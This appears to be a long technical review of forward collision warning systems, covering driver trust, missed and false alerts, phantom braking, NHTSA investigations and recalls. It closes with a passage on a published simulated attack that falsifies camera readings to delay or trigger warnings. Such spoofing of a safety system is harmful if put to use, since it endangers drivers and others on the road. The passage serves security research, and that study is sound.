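Abe's (2005) doctoral thesis, *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems*, reports on five studies and finds that early alarms made drivers release the accelerator promptly, but late alarms could delay braking when drivers followed at a long distance. One possible reason for the delay is that a driver with plenty of room waits for the alarm before doing anything.

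Late warnings also affect drivers' trust in the system. Abe and Richardson (2006), in *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, tested drivers at 40, 60 and 70 mph. Drivers' trust depended more on how promptly the alarm sounded than on any improvement in their braking. They expected the alarm before they began to brake, and trusted the system less if it came afterwards. A late warning can therefore reduce trust even when it is correct and the driver stops in time.

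All these warnings came late because of how the designers had set them. In a faulty system, the timing would vary from one warning to the next. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, simulated this at a roundabout. They randomly assigned 36 drivers to receive warnings with either small or large timing errors. Trust rose over the session with small errors and fell with large ones. Within the groups, larger errors reduced trust and safety only once the errors were already high. Drivers may therefore tolerate some variation in timing, but driving through a roundabout is a different task from following a car, so the result does not give a limit for rear-end warnings.

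### When the warning never comes

If a missing alert had the same effect as having no warning system, drivers would collide in 45.5% of events instead of 8.8%. But drivers who rely on the warning may brake even later than they would in a car with no warning system. To test for this extra harm, an experiment has to compare a system that stays silent with no system at all.

Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, made this comparison in a simulator at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. Drivers followed a car at 80 km/h on a straight, otherwise empty freeway. In each trial of about three minutes, the car ahead braked sharply once, at a random moment. The system gave a warning when the gap fell below

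V₁ × 1.0 s + V₁²/(2 × 5.88) − V₂²/(2 × 5.88)

where V₁ is the driver's speed and V₂ the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. At equal speeds the last two terms cancel, and the limit is 22 m, the distance the car travels in one second. Once the car ahead has slowed by 2 m/s, the limit rises to 29 m. Unlike the MathWorks rule, this one takes into account that the car ahead may brake to a stop.

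Each driver completed 15 trials. The warning system malfunctioned in trials 7 to 9 and worked correctly in the rest. In one experiment, with eight drivers, the malfunction was a false alert. Those drivers then trusted the system less and took longer to brake after a warning, even when the system was working again.

In the other experiment, nine new drivers experienced missing alerts instead. The car ahead braked as usual in trials 7 to 9, but the system gave no warning. In these three trials, the drivers took longest to brake after the car ahead began to brake. After trial 15, they drove three more times with no warning system. They braked significantly later when the system failed to warn them than when they had no system.

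The delay is unlikely to be due to chance. The test statistic was t = 5.10 with nine drivers, so the average delay was 1.7 times the standard deviation of the individual delays. The size of the delay is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 145% of the measured value.

The order of the trials is a bigger problem. The drives without a system always came last, when the drivers had already seen the car ahead brake 15 times, knew that no alarm would come, and could guess that the car would brake within three minutes. Part of the gap may therefore come from practice and alertness. On the other hand, the first missing alert gave drivers a reason to doubt the system in the next two trials, so the average over all three may understate how late they braked the first time.

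The drivers were institute employees whose only tasks were to hold their speed and avoid danger. The experiment suggests that relying on warnings can delay braking even without a phone or a counting task, but it did not test drivers who were looking down.

Abe and colleagues also asked drivers to rate their trust in the system on a ten-point scale. Those with more trust tended to show a longer delay, though one of the nine did not fit the pattern. However, the paper defines this delay by comparing trials 1 to 5, when the warnings still worked, to the drives without a system. Taken literally, then, trusting drivers waited longer with a working system, which is related to reliance but is not the same as responding slowly to a missing alert.

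A later simulator study of false and missing alarms supports the link with trust more directly. Abe and Richardson (2005) found in *The Human Factors of Forward Collision Warning Systems* that drivers with relatively high trust tended to brake later than those with lower trust.

### Could practice explain the delay?

Practice can have a very large effect in this kind of experiment. In the study by Lee and colleagues, drivers released the accelerator 0.44 seconds sooner the second time the car ahead braked than the first, and collisions fell from 38.3% to 12.5% of events. The drivers had become more careful about the counting task and looked at the road 45% of the time, up from 36%.

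In the part of the study that compared distracted and undistracted drivers, drivers without a warning crashed in 46.0% of events the first time and 6.0% the second. Drivers with an early warning crashed in 3.1% of events the first time, so having already experienced one surprise event reduced crashes almost as much as an early warning did.

This makes practice a serious rival explanation for the delay that Abe and colleagues found, though it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Their drivers had already seen the car ahead brake six times before the system failed in trial 7, so the comparison is not between a first and a second surprise, and most of the benefit of practice had probably come by then. Still, nothing in the experiment rules out practice as the full explanation.

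Repetition also makes it harder to measure the benefit of a working warning. Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, found that a warning had no effect the first time drivers met a braking car, but a strong effect when the event was repeated. They suggest that drivers first responded to the situation itself, then directly to the warning once they had learned what it meant. The initial distance to the car ahead strongly affected how soon drivers responded to the situation, but not how soon they responded to the warning.

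If that is right, an experiment that repeats the same emergency will overstate how much a warning helps drivers who have rarely or never heard one, as is usual on the road. It also suggests that warnings do more than draw attention, and that a trained driver may start to brake on hearing the sound, before judging the scene.

Lee and colleagues found a large benefit in the first emergency, while Aust and colleagues found none. Previous experience with the warning may explain some of the difference. Drivers in Lee and colleagues' Iowa study heard three warnings but met only two surprise emergencies. The extra warning probably came in the practice drive, when the experimenters had told them that the car ahead would brake, so they may have known what the sound meant before the first surprise emergency.

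For silent failures, the ideal experiment would put the drive without a system first, so that practice would shorten the expected delay rather than exaggerate it. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues used this order with 49 drivers in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, although they studied adaptive cruise control instead of a collision warning. Each driver followed a van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and does not respond to the van, and then did the same with adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep a 2.5-second gap. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system failed to respond the third and sixth times and gave no sign that it had failed.

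Drivers braked much later when the adaptive system failed than they had with ordinary cruise control, despite the additional practice. The main difference was that they had come to expect the adaptive system to brake. Foot position does not obviously explain the delay, because both systems control the accelerator. Drivers responded faster to the second failure than to the first, which again suggests that the first failure matters most. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine of the 49 drivers said they had not noticed any failure.

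This makes the reliance explanation more credible, but it does not replicate the result for warnings. Drivers using adaptive cruise control leave the braking to the car, while drivers with a collision warning know they still have to brake themselves, so a missing alert could well cause a smaller delay. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that their figure may be too low, because the van always braked where the road narrowed to one lane, and drivers may have learned to expect it there.

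### How expectation can delay braking

The same study tested a mathematical model of when drivers brake. A driver's reaction time depends heavily on the situation. In five earlier simulator experiments, the average time between the lead vehicle braking and the driver braking ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 seconds. It tended to be longer when the car ahead was further away and the danger took longer to become visible.

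The model starts from looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image in the driver's eye as the gap shrinks. If the vehicle fills an angle θ that grows at a rate θ̇, looming is measured as θ̇/θ, which is approximately 1 divided by the time to collision. For a driver closing at 10 m/s, looming is 0.4 per second at a gap of 25 m and 0.8 per second at 12.5 m.

Drivers do not respond to looming as such, according to the model, but to looming that they did not expect. The difference between actual and expected looming is the prediction error, ε. Evidence for braking, A, builds up as

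dA/dt = kε − m + noise

and the driver starts to brake when A reaches 1. The gain k sets how strongly the error counts. The term m stands for all other evidence for or against braking.

If the closing speed is constant, the driver expects no looming, and m and the noise are ignored, the model predicts that the driver will brake when the gap has shrunk to e^(−1/k) of its size when the driver began to watch. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated k at 2.7 from the five earlier experiments, which makes this fraction 69%. Someone who looks up at a gap of 24.8 m would start to brake at 17.1 m, about 0.8 seconds later.

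If the driver expects half of the looming because the car normally handles such situations, only the other half counts as evidence, so A takes longer to reach 1. The table compares this driver with one who has no such expectation but looks up one second later because there was no warning.

| Driver closing at 10 m/s | Gap on looking up | Gap at start of braking | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
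| Expects no looming | 24.8 m | 17.1 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| Expects half of the looming | 24.8 m | 11.8 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| Expects no looming, looks up one second later | 14.8 m | 10.2 m | 4.9 m/s² |

The last driver responds within half a second of looking up because the car ahead is already looming fast, but this quick response does not make up for the lost second. The calculation illustrates two ways relying on warnings could delay braking. A driver watching the road may need more evidence before acting, and a driver looking at a phone gathers no visual evidence until they look up.

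For adaptive cruise control, the model sets the expected looming to what the driver would see if the system were braking properly, so it predicts that the driver will respond late when the system fails. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared this explanation with another, that supervising an automated system makes drivers less alert, which the model represents as a lower value of k.

The results do not clearly favour either explanation, and both may be partly true. The expectation model predicted the average delay using only the values fitted to the ordinary cruise control drive. The alertness model needed a new value of k, but it fitted the spread of braking times better and scored better overall on a standard statistical comparison (260.4 against 266.4, where lower is better). It also predicted that the delay would shrink noticeably as the van braked harder, which the experiment did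 not confirm. When asked what first alerted them to the failure, 27 of the 49 drivers said that the car had not braked as they expected.

The original estimate of k came from only five experimental averages. Using it, the model predicted that drivers in the new experiment would brake 0.7 to 0.9 seconds later than they did. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues attributed this partly to repetition, because the earlier experiments had used only the first, surprising event. The model is better at explaining why a delay occurs than at predicting its length.

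It also does not directly describe a collision warning, since a driver with FCW has no reason to expect the car to brake. The natural extension is to count the absence of a warning as evidence against braking, which would increase m. Drivers who trust the warning completely would then have a high m and brake late, while m would not change for drivers without a warning system, who learn nothing from silence. This would produce the pattern that Abe and colleagues found, but their experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

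### How earlier warnings shape the response to a missing one

If expectation causes the delay, its length should depend on what the driver has learned to expect from the system. Abe and Richardson found this when they varied the timing of the warnings that came before a failure. A missing alarm delayed braking in drivers used to early alarms, but not in those used to late ones. A plausible reason is that drivers who usually notice the danger before the alarm never learn to wait for it.

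Abe, Itoh and Yamamura (2009), in *Effects of different alarm timings for forward collision warning system*, reached a similar result by comparing two alarm timings. One used the same stopping-distance rule for every driver, while the other came later and matched the point at which each driver ordinarily braked. Drivers braked earlier with the shared rule when the alarm worked, but the later, personal timing seemed to reduce the effect of a missing alarm.

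Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the timing that helps most when the system works may also do the most harm when it fails. The evidence for this is consistent but narrow, because every study that varied alarm timing before a missing alarm used a simulator and had Genya Abe as an author.

Drivers' past experience of system failures matters as well as the timing of warnings. In a 2019 simulator experiment, drivers had nine encounters with an automatic emergency braking system that worked perfectly, gave false alarms or missed some less serious hazards. The system then failed to detect a pedestrian in the road. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better at avoiding the pedestrian than drivers in the other two groups.

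*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports a similar result with 48 drivers on a simulated suburban route. Drivers with less sensitive braking systems were more vigilant and did better in a potentially fatal failure. More automation made drivers perform worse, whichever way the system tended to err.

Each extra missed hazard is a real danger, so these findings are not a reason to make systems miss more. Drivers in these experiments also met several misses within one session, but on the road months may pass between failures that a driver notices. Mahr (2010) suggests that very rare misses may lead drivers to trust a system too much, whereas frequent ones make them check the road for themselves. Drivers with good modern systems are probably more like the group that had seen only perfect performance.

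Drivers can also learn when a system will not warn them without first experiencing a missed warning. Koustanai, Mas and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarization with a Forward Collision Warning on driving simulator*, compared 19 drivers who had a warning system with 10 who did not. All 19 had read that the system would not detect stopped vehicles or vehicles travelling in a different direction. When a vehicle was about to cross at a junction and the system gave no warning, they released the accelerator early more often than the drivers without a system. The system was designed not to warn in this situation, so the alert was not strictly missing. But the result shows that having a warning system does not always make drivers less careful when it gives no warning.

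Seven of the 19 had also practised with missing and unnecessary warnings. In a final emergency, where the warning worked, none of them crashed, compared with 20% of the other users and 40% of the drivers without a system. The groups were so small that these differences represent only a few crashes. The practised drivers also kept a longer distance from the car ahead before the emergency, so they had more time to react whether or not a warning came.

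### How much a missing alert would have to cost

Even a large reliance penalty would not necessarily make a warning system worse than none. A rough calculation with the collision rates that Lee and colleagues measured shows why. Suppose a share f of alerts is missing, and make the most pessimistic assumption possible, that every missing alert ends in a collision. The collision rate in such emergencies would then be

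8.8% × (1 − f) + 100% × f

The worst-case collision rate stays below the 45.5% for drivers with no warning as long as less than about 40% of warnings are missing. IIHS's test cars gave no warning in roughly one in ten trials with a passenger car target and three in ten with a motorcycle, which would make the worst-case collision rates about 18% and 36%.

The real penalty is almost certainly smaller than this because some drivers will look up in time without a warning. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that drivers with a warning system look away from the road more often. If they do, they will get into more emergencies, and the benefit in each one will no longer measure the overall benefit. The calculation also assumes that alerts go missing at random, which would not be true in a deliberate attack.

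## False warnings: needless braking and lost trust

Making a collision warning system more sensitive reduces missed alerts but increases false ones. A false warning can make the driver brake needlessly when another car is close behind. It can also weaken the driver's response to the next warning, which may be real.

The immediate harm depends on how much speed the driver loses. Suppose the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way but starts later. The gap between the two cars then shrinks by

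speed lost × delay

If the following driver's delay is 1.2 seconds, slowing by 1 m/s uses up 1.2 m of the gap, which hardly matters. An unexpected stop from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) uses up 33 m, but a car following one second behind at that speed has only 27.8 m.

The delayed harm is harder to measure. It builds up over many alerts and depends on how many of them the driver had reason to take seriously.

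### Why most alerts are not emergencies

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argue that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because impending collisions make up a tiny share of the situations the system has to judge.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let p be the share of situations that are real emergencies, h the share of emergencies in which the system warns, and f the share of harmless situations in which it warns. The probability that an alert signals a real emergency is then

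hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a car closes on another vehicle 100,000 times, and 10 of these approaches are emergencies. If the system warns in 99% of the emergencies and 1% of the harmless approaches, it gives an average of 9.9 correct warnings and about 1,000 needless ones. Only about 1% of its warnings are correct, even though the system is right in 99% of all approaches.

Detecting more emergencies would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, since detecting every emergency would add only a tenth of a correct alert. Reducing false alerts would help far more, but the share of harmless approaches that set off an alert would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% before half of the alerts were correct.

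The next table applies the same calculation to the earlier example to show the consequences of combining two sensors. Each sensor independently misses 5% of real obstacles and wrongly detects an obstacle in 1% of harmless scenes.

| Rule | Correct alerts | Needless alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must detect it | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
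| Either may detect it | 10.0 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes 99% of needless alerts but loses half a correct alert. Drivers would find the resulting system far more believable.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. Jones notes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensors were wrong or the hazard goes away by itself. The distracted drivers in Lee and colleagues' simulator began braking about 1.6 seconds after a warning. If the MathWorks rule allowed for 1.6 seconds instead of 1.2, the light would turn red at 28.8 m instead of 24.8 m for a driver closing at 10 m/s. More drivers would stop in time, but the light would also turn red more often in ordinary approaches, where the car ahead is about to turn off or the driver is about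 to brake anyway.

### How often false alerts occur on the road

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a US government field test that NHTSA reported in 2005. In about 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on, 66 drivers received one warning and 0.45 false alerts per 100 miles. If the warning total includes the false alerts, almost half of all warnings had no cause that the driver could see. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would get about 45 false alerts, or nearly one a week.

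Most of the remaining warnings can't have come in emergencies either. The United States had over six million collisions in 2005, about 22% of them rear-end. Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles that year, or about 2.3 million miles per recorded rear-end collision. At one warning per 100 miles, that is about 23,000 warnings per collision. Warnings are also useful in near misses, which are much more common. But even with 100 serious near misses for every collision, only about one warning in 230 would have come in a real emergency.

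These figures describe technology that is two decades old. Sensors have improved since, so new cars probably have a lower rate of false alerts, but complaints to regulators can't show how much lower because they don't record alerts per mile.

Lees and Lee also cite a government computer simulation in which the false alarm rate ranged from 14.5% to 74.6%, depending on the warning algorithm and the type of situation. They used this range to justify making 71% of the alerts needless in their own experiment. The comparison is valid only if the simulation's rate was also the share of alerts that were false. If it was the share of harmless situations that triggered an alert, a 71% rate would mean a far worse system.

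### Eight kinds of alarm

Engineers often classify an alarm system's decisions as correct alarms, false alarms, misses or correct silences. Lees and Lee argue that this leaves out how an alarm appears to the driver. They sort alarms by whether the designers intended them, whether the driver can understand what set them off, and whether they are useful.

| Alarm type | Intended by the designers | Cause clear to the driver | Useful |
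|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No |
| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuisance | No | Yes | No |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes |
| False | No | No | No |

In this scheme, a warning about a car in the next lane is a nuisance alarm because the designers did not want it. A warning about a lead vehicle that is turning off the road is an unnecessary alarm. Drivers may not notice the difference, because in both cases they can see what caused the warning and don't need it.

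The scheme predicts that drivers will forgive a needless alarm more easily if its cause is clear. They can learn what the system reacts to from such an alarm, but not from a false alarm, which seems random.

### Testing false and unnecessary alerts

Lees and Lee tested this prediction with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35. Each drove for about 27 minutes in a stationary simulator with a real car cab, along a four-lane urban road with a 56 km/h speed limit. Sixteen drivers had no warning system. Another 16 had a system that warned only of real danger, 16 had one that also gave 12 unnecessary alerts, and 16 had one that also gave 12 false alerts.

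As a distraction, half of each group also had to scroll through ten phrases on a touchscreen and pick one that matched a phrase they had memorised. They earned ten cents for a correct answer and three cents for a wrong one. In other research, the same task made drivers glance at the screen about 25 times a minute and delayed their response to a braking car by 0.40 seconds.

All the drivers faced the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a lead vehicle slowing gently to turn right or a large vehicle drifting briefly into the driver's lane. Four were more dangerous versions of these events, in which the driver had to brake or steer. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

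All three systems warned of the five dangerous events. The two imperfect systems also gave 12 needless alerts each, which made up 71% of their 17 alerts. The unnecessary alerts sounded during the harmless events, while the false alerts sounded 100 m before or after those events, when nothing was happening.

Drivers braked at 82% of the unnecessary alerts and slowed by 3.35 m/s on average. They braked at only 35% of the false alerts and slowed by 0.23 m/s. If the driver behind reacts 1.2 seconds late, the gap shrinks by about 4 m after an unnecessary alert and 0.3 m after a false one. On this evidence, the immediate harm of a typical false alert is very small, although a few hard stops could be hidden in the average.

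Drivers in the other groups also braked for the harmless events, though less often, so the alert did not cause all of the braking at unnecessary alerts. A driver behind may also see the turning car or the drifting truck and expect the braking.

### What drivers did in the next emergency

The two imperfect systems had opposite effects on how drivers responded to later, correct warnings.

| System | Average trust (1 to 5) | Response to the four slower emergencies |
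|---|---|---|
| Accurate alerts only | 3.3 | Slowed more and steered less often than drivers with no system |
| With unnecessary alerts | 3.8 | Braked most often; also slowed more and steered less often than drivers with no system |
| With false alerts | 2.5 | Braked, slowed and steered much like drivers with no system |

Drivers trusted the system with false alerts significantly less than either of the other systems. They also complied less with its correct warnings, while unnecessary alerts increased compliance. Lees and Lee therefore recommend that designers put more effort into eliminating false alerts than unnecessary ones.

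Distracted drivers with any of the three warning systems, even the one that gave false alerts, released the accelerator sooner than those with no system. A plausible explanation is that a warning both makes the driver look up and suggests that braking is necessary. False alerts may leave drivers less convinced that they need to brake while preserving most of the effect on attention. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a warning mainly brings the driver's eyes back to the road.

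In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, Bliss and Acton (2003) studied how drivers react to alarms of varying reliability. Lees and Lee cite the study to support the idea that drivers who have had false alarms act only after confirming the danger themselves. Checking first delays a distracted driver's response somewhat, but much less than not looking up at all would.

Undistracted drivers, by contrast, released the accelerator later with the accurate system than with no system. Lees and Lee suggest that these drivers may have come to rely on the system and waited for its warning. Drivers who had received unnecessary alerts often responded before the warning sounded, so the extra alerts may have kept them watching for hazards.

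In the final emergency, when the parked car pulled out, neither the type of system nor distraction made a significant difference. Each driver met this event only once, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Collisions were too rare throughout the experiment to show whether any of the systems prevented them.

### How far these results apply to real driving

The strongest reason for caution about unnecessary alerts is that they may have worked as training. The four slower emergencies were harsher versions of the events that had set off the alerts, so drivers had practised with alerts in very similar situations. The benefit did not appear in the one emergency of a different kind. Drivers may also tire of unnecessary alerts over months of use, which a 27-minute drive can't show.

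Drivers received twelve false alerts in about 16 miles, roughly 170 times the rate in the on-road field test, so trust may decline much more slowly in real cars. But each false alert came within a few seconds of a harmless event. Some drivers may have connected the two, which would have made the alerts seem less random and reduced the damage to trust.

Lees and Lee also found no significant difference in how long drivers with and without a warning system spent on the touchscreen task. This is some evidence against the worry that warnings encourage drivers to look away from the road. But only about 30 drivers did the task, in four groups, and Lees and Lee acknowledge that their experiment could detect only large effects.

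### Do distracted drivers learn to ignore false alerts?

Gish, Mercadante and colleagues (2002) studied this question on public roads in *The Effect of False Forward Collision Warnings on Driver Responses*. They gave 16 drivers, nine younger and seven older, both correct and false warnings along a fixed route. Drivers did a speed monitoring task during all of the correct warnings and half of the false ones.

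Drivers braked for false warnings, but less often as the drive went on. They stopped responding after a few false warnings when they were free to watch the road, but the same drivers kept responding when they were distracted, no matter how many they had already received.

The design may have exaggerated this contrast. Every correct warning came during the distracting task, so any warning at another time was false. Drivers could have learned this rule without changing how they generally treat warnings when distracted.

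Distracted drivers still have good reasons to keep responding to warnings. Unlike drivers who are watching the road, they can't see at once that a warning is false. Emergencies are also more likely when the driver isn't looking. In the base-rate example, 1% of alerts were correct. If emergencies were ten times as common during distraction, 9% would be correct, so it would make sense to take these alerts more seriously.

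Lees and Lee did not find that distraction affected responses to false alerts. However, only eight distracted and eight undistracted drivers received false alerts in their study, and these were different people, whereas Gish and colleagues compared each driver with themselves. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found that a few false alarms delayed braking after later warnings, but their false-alarm trials involved only undistracted drivers.

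If Gish and colleagues are right, a false warning reduces the benefit of the next correct one less for distracted drivers than for attentive drivers, but distracted drivers also keep braking for false warnings. This needless braking matters if someone triggers false alerts on purpose.

### When the car brakes by itself

Drivers can ignore an alert, and in Lees and Lee's experiment they did not brake for 65% of the false alerts. But in phantom braking, the car brakes by itself and slows down unless the driver intervenes.

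Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested whether drivers would intervene when automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated by mistake. Their 32 participants, with an average age of 29, used partial automation in a moving simulator at up to 100 km/h on a country road. A car ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed down. The simulated AEB wrongly treated it as a stationary obstacle in the driver's own lane, gave a visual and an audible warning, and braked at 5 m/s². The drivers could see a truck behind them in the mirror. They could stop the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

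| What the driver did before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the right foot | 9 |

Of the 32 drivers, 25 failed to override the braking. Braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in 5.6 seconds. The seven drivers who succeeded took an average of 0.82 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the accelerator. By then, the car would have slowed by about 34 km/h. If the driver behind reacted 1.2 seconds late, the gap would shrink by about 11 m, compared with 33 m if the car braked to a stop.

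Moving a foot to the brake normally takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, so the second delay was unusually long. Five of the seven drivers hesitated before pressing the accelerator, and some moved back and forth between the pedals.

Written instructions did not seem to help drivers override the system. Before the drive, the 16 participants with experience of driver assistance read an information sheet, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained how to do this. Only two of them overrode it, compared with five of the 16 participants who had neither the experience nor the sheet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the sheet from that of experience.

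Paula and colleagues suggest that drivers reacted by reflex and could not recall what they had read. Many drivers may instead have believed the warning. A driver who has just heard a collision alarm and felt the car brake has good reason to suspect a real obstacle, which would make accelerating dangerous. Nine drivers had a foot on the accelerator and still did not press it. They seem more likely to have been unsure whether it was safe to accelerate than unaware that they could.

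The participants had no distracting task, and the truck gave them a reason to accelerate. Distracted drivers would probably do worse. But each participant experienced phantom braking only once, and people who have had it happen several times in their own car may respond differently.

### Investigations and recalls

The following table compares three NHTSA investigations and one recall over unwanted braking. NHTSA can demand a recall only after an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of an investigation.

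| US vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Reported crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 373 | 0 | Closed June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | 2.99 million | 2,876 | 10 | 47 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 16 | 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
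| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 421,078 | 376 | 9 | 4 | Recalled May 2026 |

The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how often cars brake needlessly. NHTSA notes that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage of both. Many drivers never report an incident, and a report does not prove that the road was clear.

NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints. It covered an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA treated the reported braking as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

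Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator, unlike most of the drivers in the simulator. One likely reason is that the braking was less alarming, since the cars slowed without stopping and gave no collision warning. If a car slowed by 10 to 20 mph and the driver behind reacted 1.2 seconds late, the gap would shrink by about 5 to 11 m. A car following one second behind at 110 km/h has a gap of about 31 m, which helps explain why NHTSA found no collisions.

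In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It closed the case because incidents had declined and the demonstrated hazard was low.

The Hyundai recall involved far fewer reports per vehicle than the Tesla case, but it did involve crashes. NHTSA's *Forward Collision Avoidance System May Activate Brakes Unexpectedly* (2026) describes the fault as premature braking. Transport Canada describes it as sudden braking when there is no risk of a collision, which a driver would experience as a false alarm. The Australian notice, *Hyundai Motor Company*, covers 36,496 Tucsons and says that the system may keep braking after the need has passed, which a driver would experience as a correct intervention that lasts too long.

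The largest investigation concerns the Honda CR-V and Accord. It also began in February 2022 and grew from about 1.7 million vehicles to 2.99 million, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. Carrier Management (2024) gives a total of 2,876 reports. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding Honda's reports and removing duplicates brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Injuries outnumber crashes, so the sudden braking itself may have hurt some people.

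NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) shows that the agency was still collecting data from Honda in July 2024. Neither of the two Honda investigations appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026.

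## Deliberate manipulation: a simulated attack on a collision warning

Unlike an accidental fault, an attack can target the second or two when a wrong alert does the most damage. Ma and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated such an attack on the MathWorks design and presented the work at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2021. They followed the error from the filter to the brake pedal, so their results include how far the simulated car ends up from the one ahead, as well as which readings were wrong.

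### What the attacker can change

The attacker wants the warning light to show a chosen colour during a chosen period. In one scenario, the car is about to hit the lead vehicle, and the attacker keeps the light from turning red until it is too late. In the other, there is no danger, and the attacker turns the light red so that the driver brakes in front of a car following closely.

The simulation's assumptions strongly favor the attacker, who has "full knowledge of the FCW system under attack", according to the team's conference poster. The attacker also sees each true measurement as it arrives and can replace the four numbers that the camera system reports: the lead vehicle's distance and speed, each measured along and across the road. The attacker cannot change the radar's four numbers. Ma and colleagues chose the camera because driver assistance increasingly uses deep learning to interpret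 images, and small, deliberate changes to an image can mislead such software. But they insert the false numbers directly, so the simulation does not show that anyone could make a real camera produce them.

Each false distance must lie between 0 and 75 m, and each false speed between −30 and 30 m/s, because a monitoring system might reject impossible values. These limits apply to each reading separately, so a speed that jumps from −10 to 30 m/s in a twentieth of a second would satisfy them, even though no car could change speed that quickly.

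Within these limits, the attacker looks for the smallest total change to the camera readings that meets two conditions. The light must show the colour the attacker wants throughout the target period, and before that period it must show the same colours as it would without an attack. The total is the sum of the squares of the individual changes, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. For example, one change of 10 adds 100 to the total, while ten changes of 1 add only 10.

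The attacker cannot see future readings, so the method predicts them by assuming that the lead vehicle keeps moving as before. The method plans all the remaining changes, makes only the first one, and plans again when the next reading arrives. This is called model predictive control. If no plan can meet both conditions, the method allows some frames with the wrong colour but keeps the violations as small as possible.

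For each scenario, Ma and colleagues recorded the camera and radar readings 20 times a second in CARLA, a driving simulator used in research. They then ran the filter on the recordings with and without the false readings. Both scenarios take place on a straight road with a clear view of a single lead vehicle. The team considers this the hardest setting for an attacker because the warning system is working under the best possible conditions.

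### A warning half a second late

In the first scenario, the car travels at 27 m/s (97 km/h) and the lead vehicle at 17 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. Without an attack, the light turns red and the driver starts braking 1.2 seconds later, when the gap is 14.57 m. Braking at 0.4g uses up 12.76 m of that, so the driver avoids the crash by 1.81 m.

The attacker suppresses the first ten red frames, which delays the warning by 0.5 seconds. (The paper's text once calls the target lights red, but its description of the setup specifies green.) The driver now starts braking with only 9.58 m left. The closing speed at impact follows from

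v² = 10² − 2 × 3.92 × 9.58 ≈ 24.9

so the car hits the lead vehicle at about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. A driver who never braked would hit it at 10 m/s, so even the late warning halves the impact speed.

The original margin of 1.81 m amounts to only 0.18 seconds at this closing speed. The alert rule leaves no margin for a driver who takes exactly 1.2 seconds to react and brakes at exactly 0.4g. The 1.81 m came from the light turning red at about 26.6 m instead of 24.8 m, presumably because the filter's estimates were slightly off. Suppressing four frames would have been enough to cause a crash, though at little more than 1 m/s. The attack succeeds partly because the design leaves so little room for delay from any cause.

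With 9.58 m left, a driver could still avoid the crash by braking harder, at 5.2 m/s² (about 0.53g). The distracted drivers in Lee and colleagues' simulator braked at 0.60g on average in their first emergency, but they took about 1.6 seconds to start braking. The table shows how the braking rate and the delay affect the result.

| Driver | Correct warning | Warning 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 1.2 s, brakes at 0.40g (the simulated driver) | Avoids the crash by 1.8 m | Hits at 5.0 m/s |
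| Reacts in 1.2 s, brakes at 0.60g | Avoids it by 6.1 m | Avoids it by 1.1 m |
| Reacts in 1.6 s, brakes at 0.60g (close to Lee and colleagues' average) | Avoids it by 2.1 m | Hits at 5.9 m/s |
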